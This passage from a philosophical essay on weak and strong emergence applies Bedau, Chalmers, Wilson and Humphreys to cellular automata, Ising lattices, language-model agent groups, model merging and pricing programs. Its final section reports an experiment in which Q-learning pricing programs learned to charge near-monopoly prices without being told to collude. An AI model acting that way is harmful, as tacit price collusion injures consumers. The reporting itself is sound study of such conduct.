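Bedau's own 2-2 Life contains one. He maintains that we cannot derive from its rule whether a pattern will grow for ever. Take any starting pattern whose top row has exactly two living cells, side by side. In the empty row above, the two cells directly over the pair each have two living neighbours, and every other cell has at most one. At the next step the new top row therefore also contains exactly one such pair, and so on at every later step. The pattern spreads upwards for ever, and we have proved it without a simulation.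 (Bedau defines growth by the number of living cells, which would take a further argument.)

Computer scientists often rely on a widely believed but unproved assumption to argue that a problem has no fast solution. One such assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). It remains open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

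Any claim of weak emergence that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis has lost that support. Hardness assumptions would not settle the R pentomino's case anyway, because they concern how the work grows across a family of larger and larger problems, and the R pentomino is a single pattern. Undecidability theorems need no such assumption, but they are also about whole families. A claim that a particular outcome is weakly emergent is best treated as a hypothesis that someone could refute by finding a shortcut.

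### What counts as a simulation

Bedau describes simulation as combining the local interactions between the parts and repeating this over time. Ordinary Game of Life programs fit this description fairly well, although they skip dead cells far from any living one. Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984, skips much more. It stores the future of each block of cells it has worked out and reuses it whenever the same block appears again, at any place or time. It can jump ahead millions of steps at once with regular patterns, but it saves little computation with disorderly ones. Hashlife uses only the ordinary rule but does not step through every micro event, so it is unclear whether it counts as a simulation or a short-cut.

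Bedau accepts that weak emergence has no sharp boundary. His scale runs from properties that have a short-cut in principle but need simulation in practice to properties whose simulation would be infinitely long. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) points to Paul Hovda's formal measure of how much simulation a derivation takes. If weak emergence comes in degrees, reporting how much work the best known method saves is more informative than calling a property emergent or not.

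Other critics think the definition admits too much. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that a random-looking, patternless grid can be as hard to derive as a grid full of gliders, and so also counts as weakly emergent. Berenstain would also require the macro state to be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of all its cells. Bedau had already accepted that the definition is broad, calling weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception" and leaving it to scientists to find the interesting cases. The extra condition picks out more interesting cases, but it measures how orderly a state is rather than how hard it is to derive.

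### Our limits and Wilson's alternative

Bedau argues that the difficulty of deriving weakly emergent behavior without simulation lies in the network of causes and would exist for any calculator, so weak emergence doesn't only reflect our own limits. Similarly, saying that White cannot force mate in fewer than five moves from a given chess position describes what a player can do, but it is not about any player's weakness.

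The philosopher Jessica Wilson thinks this kind of objectivity is not enough. *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024) argues that a property can be hard to derive from the parts and still be identical to some complicated property of them. Bedau can accept this, since he claims only that the explanation is autonomous and agrees that the whole reduces to its parts in what exists and what causes what. Wilson wants an account on which the higher-level property is distinct from any property of the parts.

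Wilson also calls her alternative "Weak emergence", but defines it differently. A higher-level feature must depend on a lower-level feature present at the same time, and must have only some of that feature's causal powers. Thirst, for example, makes a person reach for a drink, and would do so even if a different brain state had realised it.

One way to meet this condition is to eliminate degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to specify a system's state. Classical objects lack some of their constituents' quantum degrees of freedom, such as spin. Their behaviour may follow from quantum physics, but Wilson argues that they are still distinct from the quantum systems that compose them, because applying the quantum laws requires information that the classical description omits. Margaret Morrison and Maurice Lamb object that complex systems gain degrees of freedom when new quantities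 appear near critical points. Wilson replies that such systems lose others.

Wilson suggests that gliders may qualify. On an otherwise empty grid, a glider's position, direction and current shape (one of four) are enough to predict where it will be at any later time. Because of this short-cut, the later position is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, so the two notions can give different results for the same case. The glider is also a less convincing example than the classical object, because those three facts determine the state of every cell in it, so the description leaves out no detail. A glider gun fits Wilson's account better, since many different arrangements of cells can fire gliders along the same diagonal.

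### Populations of language-model agents

A language model usually computes a probability distribution for each word and samples from it, so the same agents can reach different outcomes from the same start. The micro facts include these random choices, so a complete record of them is enough to derive what happens in a particular run. Without that record, we can derive only how likely each outcome is. A population may have a shortcut for deriving those probabilities but not for deriving an individual run, much as 2-2 Life is predictable in general but not in detail.

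Many agents also read emails, web pages and other outside material. Bedau notes that to predict an open system, we would have to know in advance everything that will enter it. A log records these inputs only after they arrive, and only for the history that actually occurred. It doesn't include the different reply an agent would have received if it had sent a different email.

Weak emergence is also relative to a choice of micro level. Bedau says that a property could in principle be weakly emergent relative to one micro level and not another, but that in his experience this is only an abstract possibility. With language-model agents the choice can matter in practice, because the micro level could be the models' weights or the agents' behaviour. In the naming game that Ashery and colleagues ran with two names, an agent remembers up to five encounters, each with four possible combinations of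 its own choice and its partner's, which makes 1,365 possible memories. A table with one probability for each memory would describe the agent's behaviour in the game. We could use it to calculate what share of a very large population holds each memory after every round, and the work would not increase with the number of agents. This short-cut avoids simulating each agent, but we would still have to calculate each round in turn. If we start from the weights, we have to run the model on each memory to fill in the table.

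When agents exchange free text, there are too many possible messages to list in a table. Some outcomes can still be predicted without simulating the whole group. Yang's groups rejected the claim that the Earth is flat, but a single agent did too, so asking one agent would have been enough. Surrogate models of agent societies that need less compute may provide other shortcuts. For much of what such groups do, the best evidence of weak emergence is that nobody has found a shortcut yet. That isn't strong evidence, because people have studied these systems for only a few years.

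### Reproducing an outcome and explaining it

If we rerun a group of agents with the same inputs and random choices and get the same result, we have shown that the micro facts were sufficient for that result, but not which of them mattered. Bedau acknowledges that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey, and that its accidental details can obscure a simpler explanation at the macro level.

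Simulations are more useful for explanation when we experiment on them. Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which simulated agents search a grid for resources. Genes determine how each agent responds to its surroundings, and in a later version another gene sets how often its offspring's genes mutate. Over tens of thousands of steps, natural selection lowered mutation rates to roughly between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Bedau hypothesized that such rates balance keeping genes that work with trying new ones. To test this, the experimenters scrambled the behavioural genes of every living agent at step 333,333, so that there was nothing worth keeping. Mutation rates rose sharply, then fell again as the population recovered.

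The original runs had only reproduced the fall in mutation rates, while the intervention gave evidence about its cause. Similarly, rerunning the naming game would only have confirmed that M usually beats Q. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues had to measure how a single agent responds to particular memories.

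## Whether deterministic programs can show strong emergence

Every property that Bedau calls weakly emergent follows from the micro facts, even if we can derive it only by simulation. A strongly emergent property would not follow from those facts. Groups of language-model agents do things that nobody can trace to the code of any one agent, but whether they could have strongly emergent properties depends partly on how strong emergence is defined.

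### Broad's laws, Chalmers's truths and Wilson's powers

Broad pictured nature as a series of orders, in which things of each order are made up of things from the order below. A trans-ordinal law connects two adjacent orders by stating that lower-order things, in a certain arrangement, have a property that nobody could deduce from their lower-order properties and the laws of composition found at lower levels. The components and their arrangement still completely determine the property, so every sample of silver chloride, for example, behaves like every other. But the trans-ordinal law is an ultimate fact that does not follow from any other law.

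To separate this from mere difficulty, Broad imagines a mathematical archangel who sees atoms as easily as we see haystacks and can do any calculation. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce from the structure of atoms that nitrogen and hydrogen form a gas that dissolves readily in water. If the properties of compounds are emergent, the archangel has to observe a sample, just as we do.

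The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent from a low-level domain when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths in that domain. A later wording, which Closer To Truth quotes, adds that the phenomenon must arise from the domain. Without this condition, the weather in Lisbon would count as strongly emergent from a sorting program. Like Broad, Chalmers thinks the low-level facts systematically determine such a phenomenon, but only because of an extra fundamental law. In a world without that law, the same low-level facts could occur without the phenomenon.

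Wilson calls a feature strongly emergent if it depends on a lower-level feature present at the same time and has at least one causal power that the lower-level feature lacks. This condition is demanding because the lower-level feature belongs to the whole configuration of parts. A group of a thousand trading agents would need a power that the thousand agents, connected as they are, do not have. The group's ability to crash a market when a single agent cannot would not be enough.

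Wilson rejects definitions based on failures of deduction or prediction. Mill and Broad reasonably treated such failures as signs of something fundamentally new, but scientists have since discovered and built complex systems, such as the Game of Life, that are unpredictable yet clearly contain no new powers.

### The argument from determinism

Write s(t) for the states of all the components at step t, u(t) for everything that reaches them from outside, and m(t) for the macro state. Let F stand for all the programs and their connections, and let g be the rule that reads the macro state off the component states:

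s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t))

m(t) = g(s(t))

For the two Amazon sellers, s is the pair of prices, F is the pair of pricing rules, and g might indicate whether the book costs more than a million dollars.

The argument against strong emergence has three premises. First, the programs and inputs fix each next state. Second, the component states make up the macro state, so the same s always gives the same m. The starting state and the inputs therefore fix the macro state at every later step. After two steps, for example, it is

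m(2) = g(F(F(s(0), u(0)), u(1))).

The third premise is that anyone who has F, g, the starting state and the inputs can work this out by applying F repeatedly. It follows that every truth about what the group does at a given step is fixed and derivable in principle. No truth about behaviour is left for one of Broad's extra laws to supply, and Chalmers's definition is not met either. Chalmers draws this conclusion about cellular automata: their patterns may surprise us, but they follow from the rules and the initial conditions. Wilson's definition requires a further step. Whatever the group does to one of its own components, F already does from the states of the components and the inputs, so the group needs no additional power. (Kim's exclusion argument generalises this step.)

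The second premise holds for a consensus, a deadlock or a price, but other descriptions of a group depend on facts outside it. For example, whether a transfer between two trading programs repays a debt depends on contracts and courts, so two groups could match in every component state while the transfer repays a debt in only one of them. We can restore the premise by adding those outside facts to the base, but the base then includes people. Wilson thinks the best argument for strongly emergent artefacts rests on the role of minds in deciding what an artefact is for, and that whether this argument succeeds depends on whether the minds themselves have strongly emergent features.

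Researchers sometimes reject the third premise because a model has failed. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2023) describes a simulated system whose macro properties are hard to predict from below. Equations for the system's averages predict these properties well only after somebody fits them to the simulation's results, and a model built up from the micro level gets them wrong. The paper concludes that some of the properties should count as strongly emergent. But the simulation produced these properties from the micro rules, and running it is a derivation, so only the attempted shortcut failed. Broad noticed that chemists must study actual compounds whether or not chemistry is emergent. Similarly, having to run a group of agents to find out what it does is not evidence of a trans-ordinal law.

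### Undecidable but determined

The third premise covers what a system does at a given step, but applying F repeatedly may never answer a question about the system's entire endless future, such as whether a pattern will ever stop growing.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such an algorithm, H, existed. We could then write a program D that reads the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When we give D its own code, it does the opposite of what H's output indicates, so H is wrong about D.

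*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) transfers this result to the Ising lattice, a model of a magnet. The lattice is a grid of spins, each with the value 0 or 1, and its energy depends on the values of neighbouring spins and on an external magnetic field. It is infinite but repeats a single block of interactions, so a short list specifies all of them. The problem is to find the values of the spins when the lattice's energy is as low as possible.

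In their proof, Gu and colleagues build a computer out of this lowest-energy state. They design blocks of spins that reach their lowest energy only when the spins on one edge are the correct logical function of the spins on the opposite edge. When the blocks are fitted together, successive layers of the lattice represent successive steps of a one-dimensional cellular automaton, and a magnetic field along the first layer sets its starting pattern. Some cellular automata can carry out any computation, so some lattices can too. They then add "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all 1 or all 0 depending on whether a particular cell is alive. If these blocks are large enough, the magnetisation of the lattice (the proportion of its spins with value 1) shows how many of the automaton's cells are alive on average over all time. That average can depend on the result of the computation, so no algorithm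 can always calculate the magnetisation, because it could then also answer questions that are known to be undecidable.

Gu and colleagues conclude that any macroscopic law about such a property must be logically independent of the fundamental interactions. In *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes also use an undecidable question to argue for strong emergence.

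However, a property that no algorithm can compute may still be completely determined. Two lattices with the same blocks and the same field along the edge have the same lowest-energy states. The theorem rules out only a single method for finding the magnetisation of every lattice, so we may still be able to find it for a particular one. Gu and colleagues also have a stronger result, that for some particular lattice no proof of the correct value exists. They suggest that scientists might then have to adopt the value as an axiom, perhaps on the basis of experiments. But if a program will in fact run for ever and our axioms cannot prove it, adding the axiom that it never stops records something that its code already settles, and the opposite axiom would be false. One of Broad's trans-ordinal laws would instead settle something that the lower-level laws leave open.

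Whether these lattices meet Chalmers's definition depends on what "deducible in principle" means. If it means that a finite proof exists, some of their properties are not deducible. But Chalmers also imagines a being who knows every low-level fact throughout space and time. Such a being would know the value of every spin and could average them to get the magnetisation, without any extra law. The lattices do not meet Wilson's definition, because nothing in the proof gives the magnetisation a new power.

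Real computers are finite, and Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists think the behaviour of any finite system is computable. They reply that we understand real materials through concepts, such as the phase transition, that strictly apply only to infinite systems. That reply concerns understanding and doesn't make a finite machine's behaviour undecidable. A closed deterministic machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so within that many steps it must stop or begin to repeat itself. With only 300 bits this could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, so the guarantee has no practical value. A follow-up, *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012), connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices with NP-complete problems about finite ones. In a finite lattice, the question becomes decidable but is still hard, because nobody has found a method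 that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, although their solutions are quick to check.

### Rules that respond to the whole

Programmers can easily write a rule that responds to a large pattern. Suppose we add a rule to the Game of Life that kills every cell on the grid one step after a particular arrangement of 100 by 100 cells appears. Someone who read the whole program could derive this effect immediately, even though it can't be derived from the ordinary rule alone.

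Chalmers describes a possible kind of natural law with the same structure, a configurational law. Under such a law, certain consequences follow whenever a certain high-level configuration occurs. The ordinary low-level laws and the initial conditions would then not be enough to predict either low-level or high-level events. In the altered Game of Life, the ordinary rule gives the wrong future for both the individual cells and the pattern they form.

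Chalmers also notes that we could make the low-level laws complete again by adding very complicated ones for the special configurations. The ordinary rule of the Game of Life depends on nine cells, so a table of 2⁹ = 512 entries can specify it. A table covering every arrangement of a 100 by 100 patch would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number with 3,011 digits. Chalmers thinks this redescription leaves the substance unchanged. We would only have to rephrase the claim to say that the low-level laws are incomplete without those that refer to large configurations.

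Suppose an exchange stops trading for fifteen minutes whenever its index falls by 7 percent in a day. The trading agents' code contains nothing about the halt, and we can't derive it from their individual rules or their connections to one another. If we take only the agents as the base, the fall in the index seems to have a new power, since it stops orders that would otherwise have gone through. We can derive the halt once we add the exchange's program to the base.

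The larger base is the better choice. The exchange runs a program that collects the prices, calculates the index and compares it with a threshold, and that program is another component of the system. We left it out because we thought of the traders as the whole system. The rule in the altered Game of Life is harder to treat this way. If we consider the grid as its own world, nothing in that world collects the states of the 10,000 cells, and its inhabitants could reasonably call the rule a fundamental law about large patterns. On an actual computer, though, a loop in the program checks the cells one after another.

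An engineer can test whether a group of programs has a power of its own over its components. If it had one, some component would at some point do something that its code, state and inputs do not produce. The engineer can record everything a component receives, including its random numbers, and run it again alone from the same starting state. If the outputs match, the group affected the component only through its inputs.

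A mismatch is a reason to look for a missing input. For example, servers that run language models often process many requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware rounds its sums. The same prompt can then produce a different word depending on how busy the server is. Strangers' requests may thus affect an agent's output through a connection that no diagram of the system shows.

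### The collapse problem

Some critics think strong emergence fails even in chemistry. In *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor restates an objection she published in 2015. For Broad, table salt's solubility in water would be emergent if nobody could deduce it from studying sodium and chlorine separately. But sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound with chlorine. If we include this among sodium's properties, the deduction is trivial and the solubility no longer counts as emergent. Defenders could exclude such dispositions from the properties used in the deduction, but they would need a reason other than saving the example. Taylor adds that other versions of the collapse problem use properties that are not dispositions.

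Broad similarly wrote that it makes little practical difference whether we say that elements have countless "latent" properties, each appearing only in combination with certain other elements, or that we lack a law for how their known properties combine.

In chemistry the added property looks like a cheat, because we learn of it only by making the compound. A deterministic program has the property from the start, because its code fixes a response to every input in every state, including inputs that only a group would ever send it. If the program sells when five others sell, that disposition is in its code before it interacts with any others. The same is true of a language model, except that its weights usually fix probabilities rather than a single response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 pieces, so nobody could list the responses, but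 the weights fix them all. The tendency that moved the naming game towards M was already present in the single agent.

Taylor responds to the collapse problem by defining emergence in terms of explanation. A macro property is emergent if there is no available explanation of why, as a matter of natural necessity, components combined in a certain way always produce a whole with that property. Adding a disposition to the base, such as sodium's disposition to form a soluble compound with chlorine, does not then remove the emergence, because a fact cannot explain itself.

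Unlike sodium's, the dispositions of programs often pass this test. The two multipliers, and the fact that each program reads the other's price, explain the Amazon spiral without assuming that either program has a tendency to cause spirals. For groups of language-model agents, an explanation of this kind is often unavailable, so their behaviour may be emergent in Taylor's sense. But she stresses that this alone does not establish that the property is metaphysically autonomous.

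Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson offer four ways to save strong emergence from collapse. In one, the emergent feature has the new power directly, and the base has it only indirectly, by giving rise to the feature. Taylor objects that we can call a later cause in a chain more direct because it is closer in time to the effect, but a feature and its base exist together, so it is unclear what would justify the distinction between them. With programs, the components seem to have the power more directly, since a price spiral raises tomorrow's price only because one program reads a number and multiplies it.

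Wilson's preferred solution ties powers to fundamental interactions. A magnet, for example, attracts pins because of electromagnetism, not gravity. A power can be new relative to the physical interactions even though the base has it relative to all interactions, including a new one. The trading halt is also new relative to one base but not another. But physicists have independent reasons to distinguish electromagnetism from gravity, while the traders' code and the exchange's code are both ordinary programs running on the same kind of machine.

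### Faults, timing and people

No real group of programs is completely closed or deterministic. Cosmic rays flip bits in memory, small delays decide which of two programs gets a lock first, and users type commands. None of this follows from the code, but we can treat all of it as input in the argument from determinism. A random fault can change what a group does without giving the group any power of its own.

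It would be different if the group's behaviour affected the faults. *Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (Kent, 2019) describes such a system, based on rule 110, a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Gliders travel across a regularly repeating background. At one moment, a single cell has a small chance of flipping. Kent tried 21 positions for the flip between two gliders that were about to meet, and for six of them the same gliders eventually emerged as without a flip.

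Kent then adds a rule about the system as a whole. This rule gives each possible outcome a weight, multiplies the outcome's probability by that weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the chance of a flip is 21 percent, divided equally among the 21 cells, and the rule gives weight 1 to outcomes with the usual gliders and 0 to all others.

| What happens | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule |
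|---|---|---|
| No flip | 79% | 92.9% |
| A flip that leaves the outcome unchanged | 6% | 7.1% |
| A flip that changes the outcome | 15% | 0% |

The gliders now seem to protect themselves from errors, yet every cell still follows rule 110 unless it is flipped. Different weights could make an unlikely outcome certain. For example, three of the flips led to the same single glider, and a rule that allowed only this result would raise its probability from 3 percent to 100 percent.

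Strong emergence in a computer could look like the faults in this model, which depend on a large-scale pattern in a way that no local cause explains. Chance is essential, because if flips never occurred, the rule would have no probabilities to change. Even here, whether the emergence counts as strong depends on which lower-level theory is taken as the base. Kent points out that a deeper theory might contain hidden signals that travel from the gliders to the distant cells and adjust their chances of error. Engineers who found such a pattern in a data centre would first suspect heat, electrical load or a software bug, and one of these would nearly always be the cause.

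Human choices are a harder case, because some philosophers think they are strongly emergent. Wilson argues that we experience ourselves as choosing freely in a way that goes beyond any law of nature, and that we may take this experience at face value unless we have good reason not to. The best-known challenge is Benjamin Libet's finding that unconscious brain activity begins about 400 milliseconds before people report an urge to move a finger. Wilson replies that the choice and the brain activity may begin together, with the conscious thought taking a moment longer to register.

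This defends free will against one experiment, but the argument still relies heavily on introspection. A person who notices no law behind a choice has not observed that there is none. Even if Wilson is right, the new power belongs to the people. In a market where people and programs trade, the programs would receive the effects of that power as inputs and respond as their code requires.

### Consciousness

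The argument from determinism is about behaviour, so it does not settle whether a group of programs could have conscious experiences. Chalmers believes consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. He concludes that brain states give rise to experiences through fundamental psychophysical laws that do not follow from physics. Similarly, Broad argues that even if chemistry is mechanistic, his archangel could predict what ammonia does to the nose and nerves but not how it smells.

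If this is right, the second premise fails for experience. The component states might give rise to an experience without constituting it, and only an extra law would connect the two. We can't learn from F or g whether such a law applies to computers.

Wilson rejects both of Chalmers's arguments. She replies to the first that having an experience may be the only way to know certain physical facts, in which case the scientist's physical knowledge was incomplete. Against the second, she argues that we should judge what is possible by seeking the best overall explanation, and that it is far from clear that this method supports the possibility of a world of unconscious duplicates. She concludes that the arguments do not establish strong emergence, which leaves open whether consciousness is strongly emergent.

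The two definitions also give different results for a conscious program. If the machine runs its code correctly, an experience cannot change the output in any way the code does not already provide for. The experience could still be strongly emergent under Chalmers's definition, because he accepts that a new quality could in principle arise without affecting anything at the lower level, but not under Wilson's, because it would have no new power. A program's statement that it is conscious is poor evidence for strong emergence, because the code and inputs explain the statement whether or not there is any experience.

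Kent repeats William James's objection to the view that experiences have no effects. If pain does nothing, it is an astonishing coincidence that it accompanies injury rather than eating. This gives defenders of strong emergence a reason to look for experiences that affect matter, but no such effect can occur in a program that runs as written.

### The case for strong emergence and Bedau's objection

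The best argument for strong emergence is that experiments could confirm it. Broad saw no reason why new kinds of behaviour should not appear at certain levels of complexity. Wilson argues that this would not conflict with known laws such as F = ma, because a new force would be added to the others in the equation. When energy seemed to go missing in the radioactive decay of atomic nuclei, which are complex objects, physicists posited a new fundamental interaction, the weak nuclear force. Apparent violations of conservation laws in other complex systems could likewise be evidence of a strongly emergent power. Chalmers's best candidate outside consciousness is quantum measurement, because on some interpretations a special law applies only when a measurement takes place.

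Bedau accepts that strong emergence is possible and that we should believe in it if the evidence is good enough, but he thinks it is scientifically irrelevant. He writes that nearly all attempts to provide evidence for it rely on one example, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's account of consciousness from the 1960s. And since strongly emergent powers would be brute facts, scientists could not explain them.

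The objection about evidence is stronger than the one about brute facts. Physics relies on very useful forces that it does not explain further, and a strongly emergent force with a precise law could be useful in the same way. But Wilson herself finds little support at present for strong emergence in complex systems that do not involve minds.

Bedau's objection is even more convincing for programs. Physicists may have missed some laws of nature, but programmers write the rules of a software system. A new force could affect the hardware, but it would show up as a fault in a particular machine. Someone who attributes surprising behaviour in a group of programs to strong emergence is therefore likely to stop looking for the cause too early. It may be an exchange's halt rule, a crowded server or a response that nobody had tested.

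## When interaction changes the components

The pricing algorithms, locks and cellular automata considered so far follow fixed rules, but learning programs change their behaviour as they run. Some philosophers look for emergence in changes of this sort. Sartenaer and Baysan (2021), in *Non-standard approaches to emergence*, call such accounts diachronic because they hold that the emergent thing comes after what it depends on, instead of existing alongside it. If such accounts are right, explaining a whole by its parts can fail because the explanation describes the parts as they were before they interacted.

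### Fusion

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most radical account of this kind in *How Properties Emerge* (1997). It concerns property instances, that is, particular things having particular properties at particular times. Write P(x)(t₁) for the fact that x has property P at time t₁, and Q(y)(t₁) for the fact that y has Q at that time. Both instances belong to level i of some hierarchy, such as the level of atoms. The fusion operation, written ∗, turns them into a single instance at level i + 1:

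[P(x)(t₁) ∗ Q(y)(t₁)] = [P ∗ Q](x + y)(t₁′)

The time t₁′ is slightly later than t₁ because fusion usually takes time. The objects x and y usually survive side by side, but the two original property instances cease to exist in producing the new one, and the process uses up some of their causal powers. Treating the effects of the fused instance as the separate effects of P(x) and Q(y) would misrepresent them. Humphreys insists that ∗ stands for a physical process, not for a logical step such as joining two descriptions with "and".

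Humphreys wanted to avoid the causal exclusion argument, which holds that if micro causes are sufficient for an effect, macro states have no causal role. The argument treats the micro and macro states as competing causes of the same effect, but after fusion the micro states P(x) and Q(y) no longer exist. The fused instance can cause another instance at its own level, which may later break up into separate instances at level i. Earlier events at level i may still determine later ones, but the causal chain between them passes through a higher level. Supervenience also fails, since at t₁′ there may be nothing at level i for the fused instance to supervene on.

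Entangled quantum particles are the best example. Their joint state determines the state of each particle but not vice versa, whereas supervenience requires the parts to determine the whole. Tiehen and Kronz (2002) developed the proposal in more detail in *Emergence and Quantum Mechanics* and judged it to have substantial limitations.

Manafu (2015), in *The Prospects for Fusion Emergence*, reviews two objections Wong made to fusion emergence in 2006. First, a system may need the properties that fusion destroys, because they also hold its structure together. Second, many higher-level properties have simultaneous lower-level correlates, as mental states do in the brain, but fusion implies that the lower-level properties no longer exist. Wong also thought emergence did not require this loss, because if an emergent property adds to the underlying dynamics instead of duplicating them, the two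 do not compete.

Humphreys replied in 2008 that only some of a system's properties fuse, or only part of each, and that the rest keep the system working. Manafu finds this coherent but possibly ad hoc, because nothing explains why the properties that can fuse should be exactly the ones the system can do without. Also, if enough of P remains to serve as the correlate that Wong asks for, what remains can also be a rival cause.

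Humphreys's main example outside quantum entanglement was the covalent bond, in which two atoms share electrons. He contrasted it with the ionic bond, which he took to be a mere arrangement of charged atoms. Manafu objects that chemists place bonds on a continuous scale, according to the difference in the two atoms' electronegativity, or how strongly they attract electrons. Chemists usually call a bond ionic if the difference exceeds about 1.6 and covalent if it is below about 0.5, but textbooks vary, and a purely ionic bond cannot exist. It is hard to see where on this scale the atoms' original properties would cease to exist.

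### Merging and distilling models

Model merging seems to be the closest thing to fusion in software. An engineer takes two neural networks with the same layout and averages their corresponding weights. Nobody can recover the originals from the result, because infinitely many pairs of networks have the same average. The merged network may also behave unlike either original. Suppose a network has two hidden units. Each multiplies the input x by an incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

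| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A and B do the same job with their units in opposite order, and their average does nothing. (Engineers usually merge models that they have fine-tuned from a common ancestor, whose units still line up, and this often works well.)

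Merging two models still isn't fusion. In Humphreys's account, the loss of the original instances is part of how the new one comes about, but merging reads two files and writes a third, so the originals survive. A defender of fusion could reply that a saved copy is a different instance of the same weights, and that only the instances that take part have to disappear. But if an engineer writes the averaged weights over model A in the computer's memory and deletes every other copy of A, A disappears only because of where the engineer chose to put the result. Writing it to another address would have produced the same merged model and left A intact. Quantum states fit Humphreys's account better, since the no-cloning theorem rules out a general method of copying an unknown state beforehand.

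Wong's point about correlates also applies here. Whatever the merged model does, its weights and memory states are present at the same moment, and an engineer can read them. The micro causes still exist, so the merger does not escape the exclusion problem. The same is true of any program on an ordinary computer.

Distillation is further from fusion. An engineer trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of one or more teachers, and only the student changes. That change makes distillation a candidate for the broader notion that Humphreys developed later.

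### Transformation without fusion

In a review of Humphreys's 2016 book *Emergence*, Yates (2018) explains that fusion became a limiting case of what Humphreys calls transformational emergence. Transformational emergence contrasts with generative atomism, the view that a system's properties follow from the properties of its atoms and the laws that govern those atoms in isolation. What counts as an atom depends on the theory. For example, a person is an atom of everyday psychology with respect to belief, since no part of a person has beliefs. Generative atomism requires that atoms never change their essential properties, but transformation occurs when interaction, or membership of a larger whole, changes them.

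Humphreys adds positive criteria. Emergence is a relation, so an emergent thing must emerge from something, and it must have at least some of these features: novelty, autonomy and holism. A thing is novel relative to a domain if the domain does not yield it under a suitable rule, such as deduction or causation. Different rules give different kinds of novelty, and Yates complains that it is not always clear which kind Humphreys means.

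Humphreys illustrates the idea in *1. Transformational Emergence* with a mob. Normally rational people assemble, influence one another over time, and become irrational and violent, now following the patterns of abnormal psychology. The group's violence may well reduce to the psychology of these changed individuals, even if it does not reduce to their psychology before they assembled. The explanation needs neither a separate level for the group nor any influence from the group down to its members.

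Humphreys uses the mob only to motivate the idea, because neuroscience might one day explain both the normal and the abnormal behaviour in terms of unchanging atoms. Humphreys prefers the example of the muon, in *2. The Origin of the Universe Argument*. According to the Standard Model of particle physics, a muon has no parts, yet after about two microseconds it usually turns into an electron and two neutrinos. Those particles were not inside the muon, so the change is not a decomposition.

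In *A New Look at Emergence*, Guay and Sartenaer (2016) set two conditions for a later state of a system to emerge from an earlier one. First, a continuous process, which may be deterministic, must lead from the earlier state to the later one without intervention from outside the domain. Second, the later state must contain entities, properties or powers that are impossible under the laws governing the earlier state, so that different laws now apply.

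*Emergent Quasiparticles* (Guay and Sartenaer, 2017) uses the example of the fractional quantum Hall effect, which physicists discovered in 1982 by studying electrons at very low temperatures in a strong magnetic field. Robert Laughlin explained the effect by excitations that carry a fraction of an electron's charge. According to the paper, he regards these excitations as new particles, as fundamental as electrons, although they exist only under special conditions.

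Humphreys counts a transformation as ontological emergence only if no deeper theory explains it. Yates points out that this makes the transformation a brute fact, although Humphreys had promised an account without brute facts. Yates also asks why Humphreys doesn't accept a weaker, relative notion of emergence, under which a mob is emergent relative to ordinary psychology but not to neuroscience. The relative notion is much easier to apply to learning programs.

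### Pricing programs that learn

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) describes the best-known experiment on learning sellers. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices, with access to the prices both had charged in the previous period. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

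Both programs used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimates. An entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run profit from charging price a when s is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 225 such pairs and 15 prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. After charging a, earning profit π and arriving at the new pair s′, the program corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × highest Q in s′)

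Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, an old estimate of 6, a profit of 0.3 and a highest next estimate of 6.2 give a new estimate of about 6.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes.

In the baseline market, each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, was about 1.47 and gave each seller a profit of 0.22 per period. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, was about 1.92 and gave each seller 0.34. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs' profits were typically 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The baseline figure was about 85 percent, or a profit of 0.32 per seller, although the programs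 needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach it.

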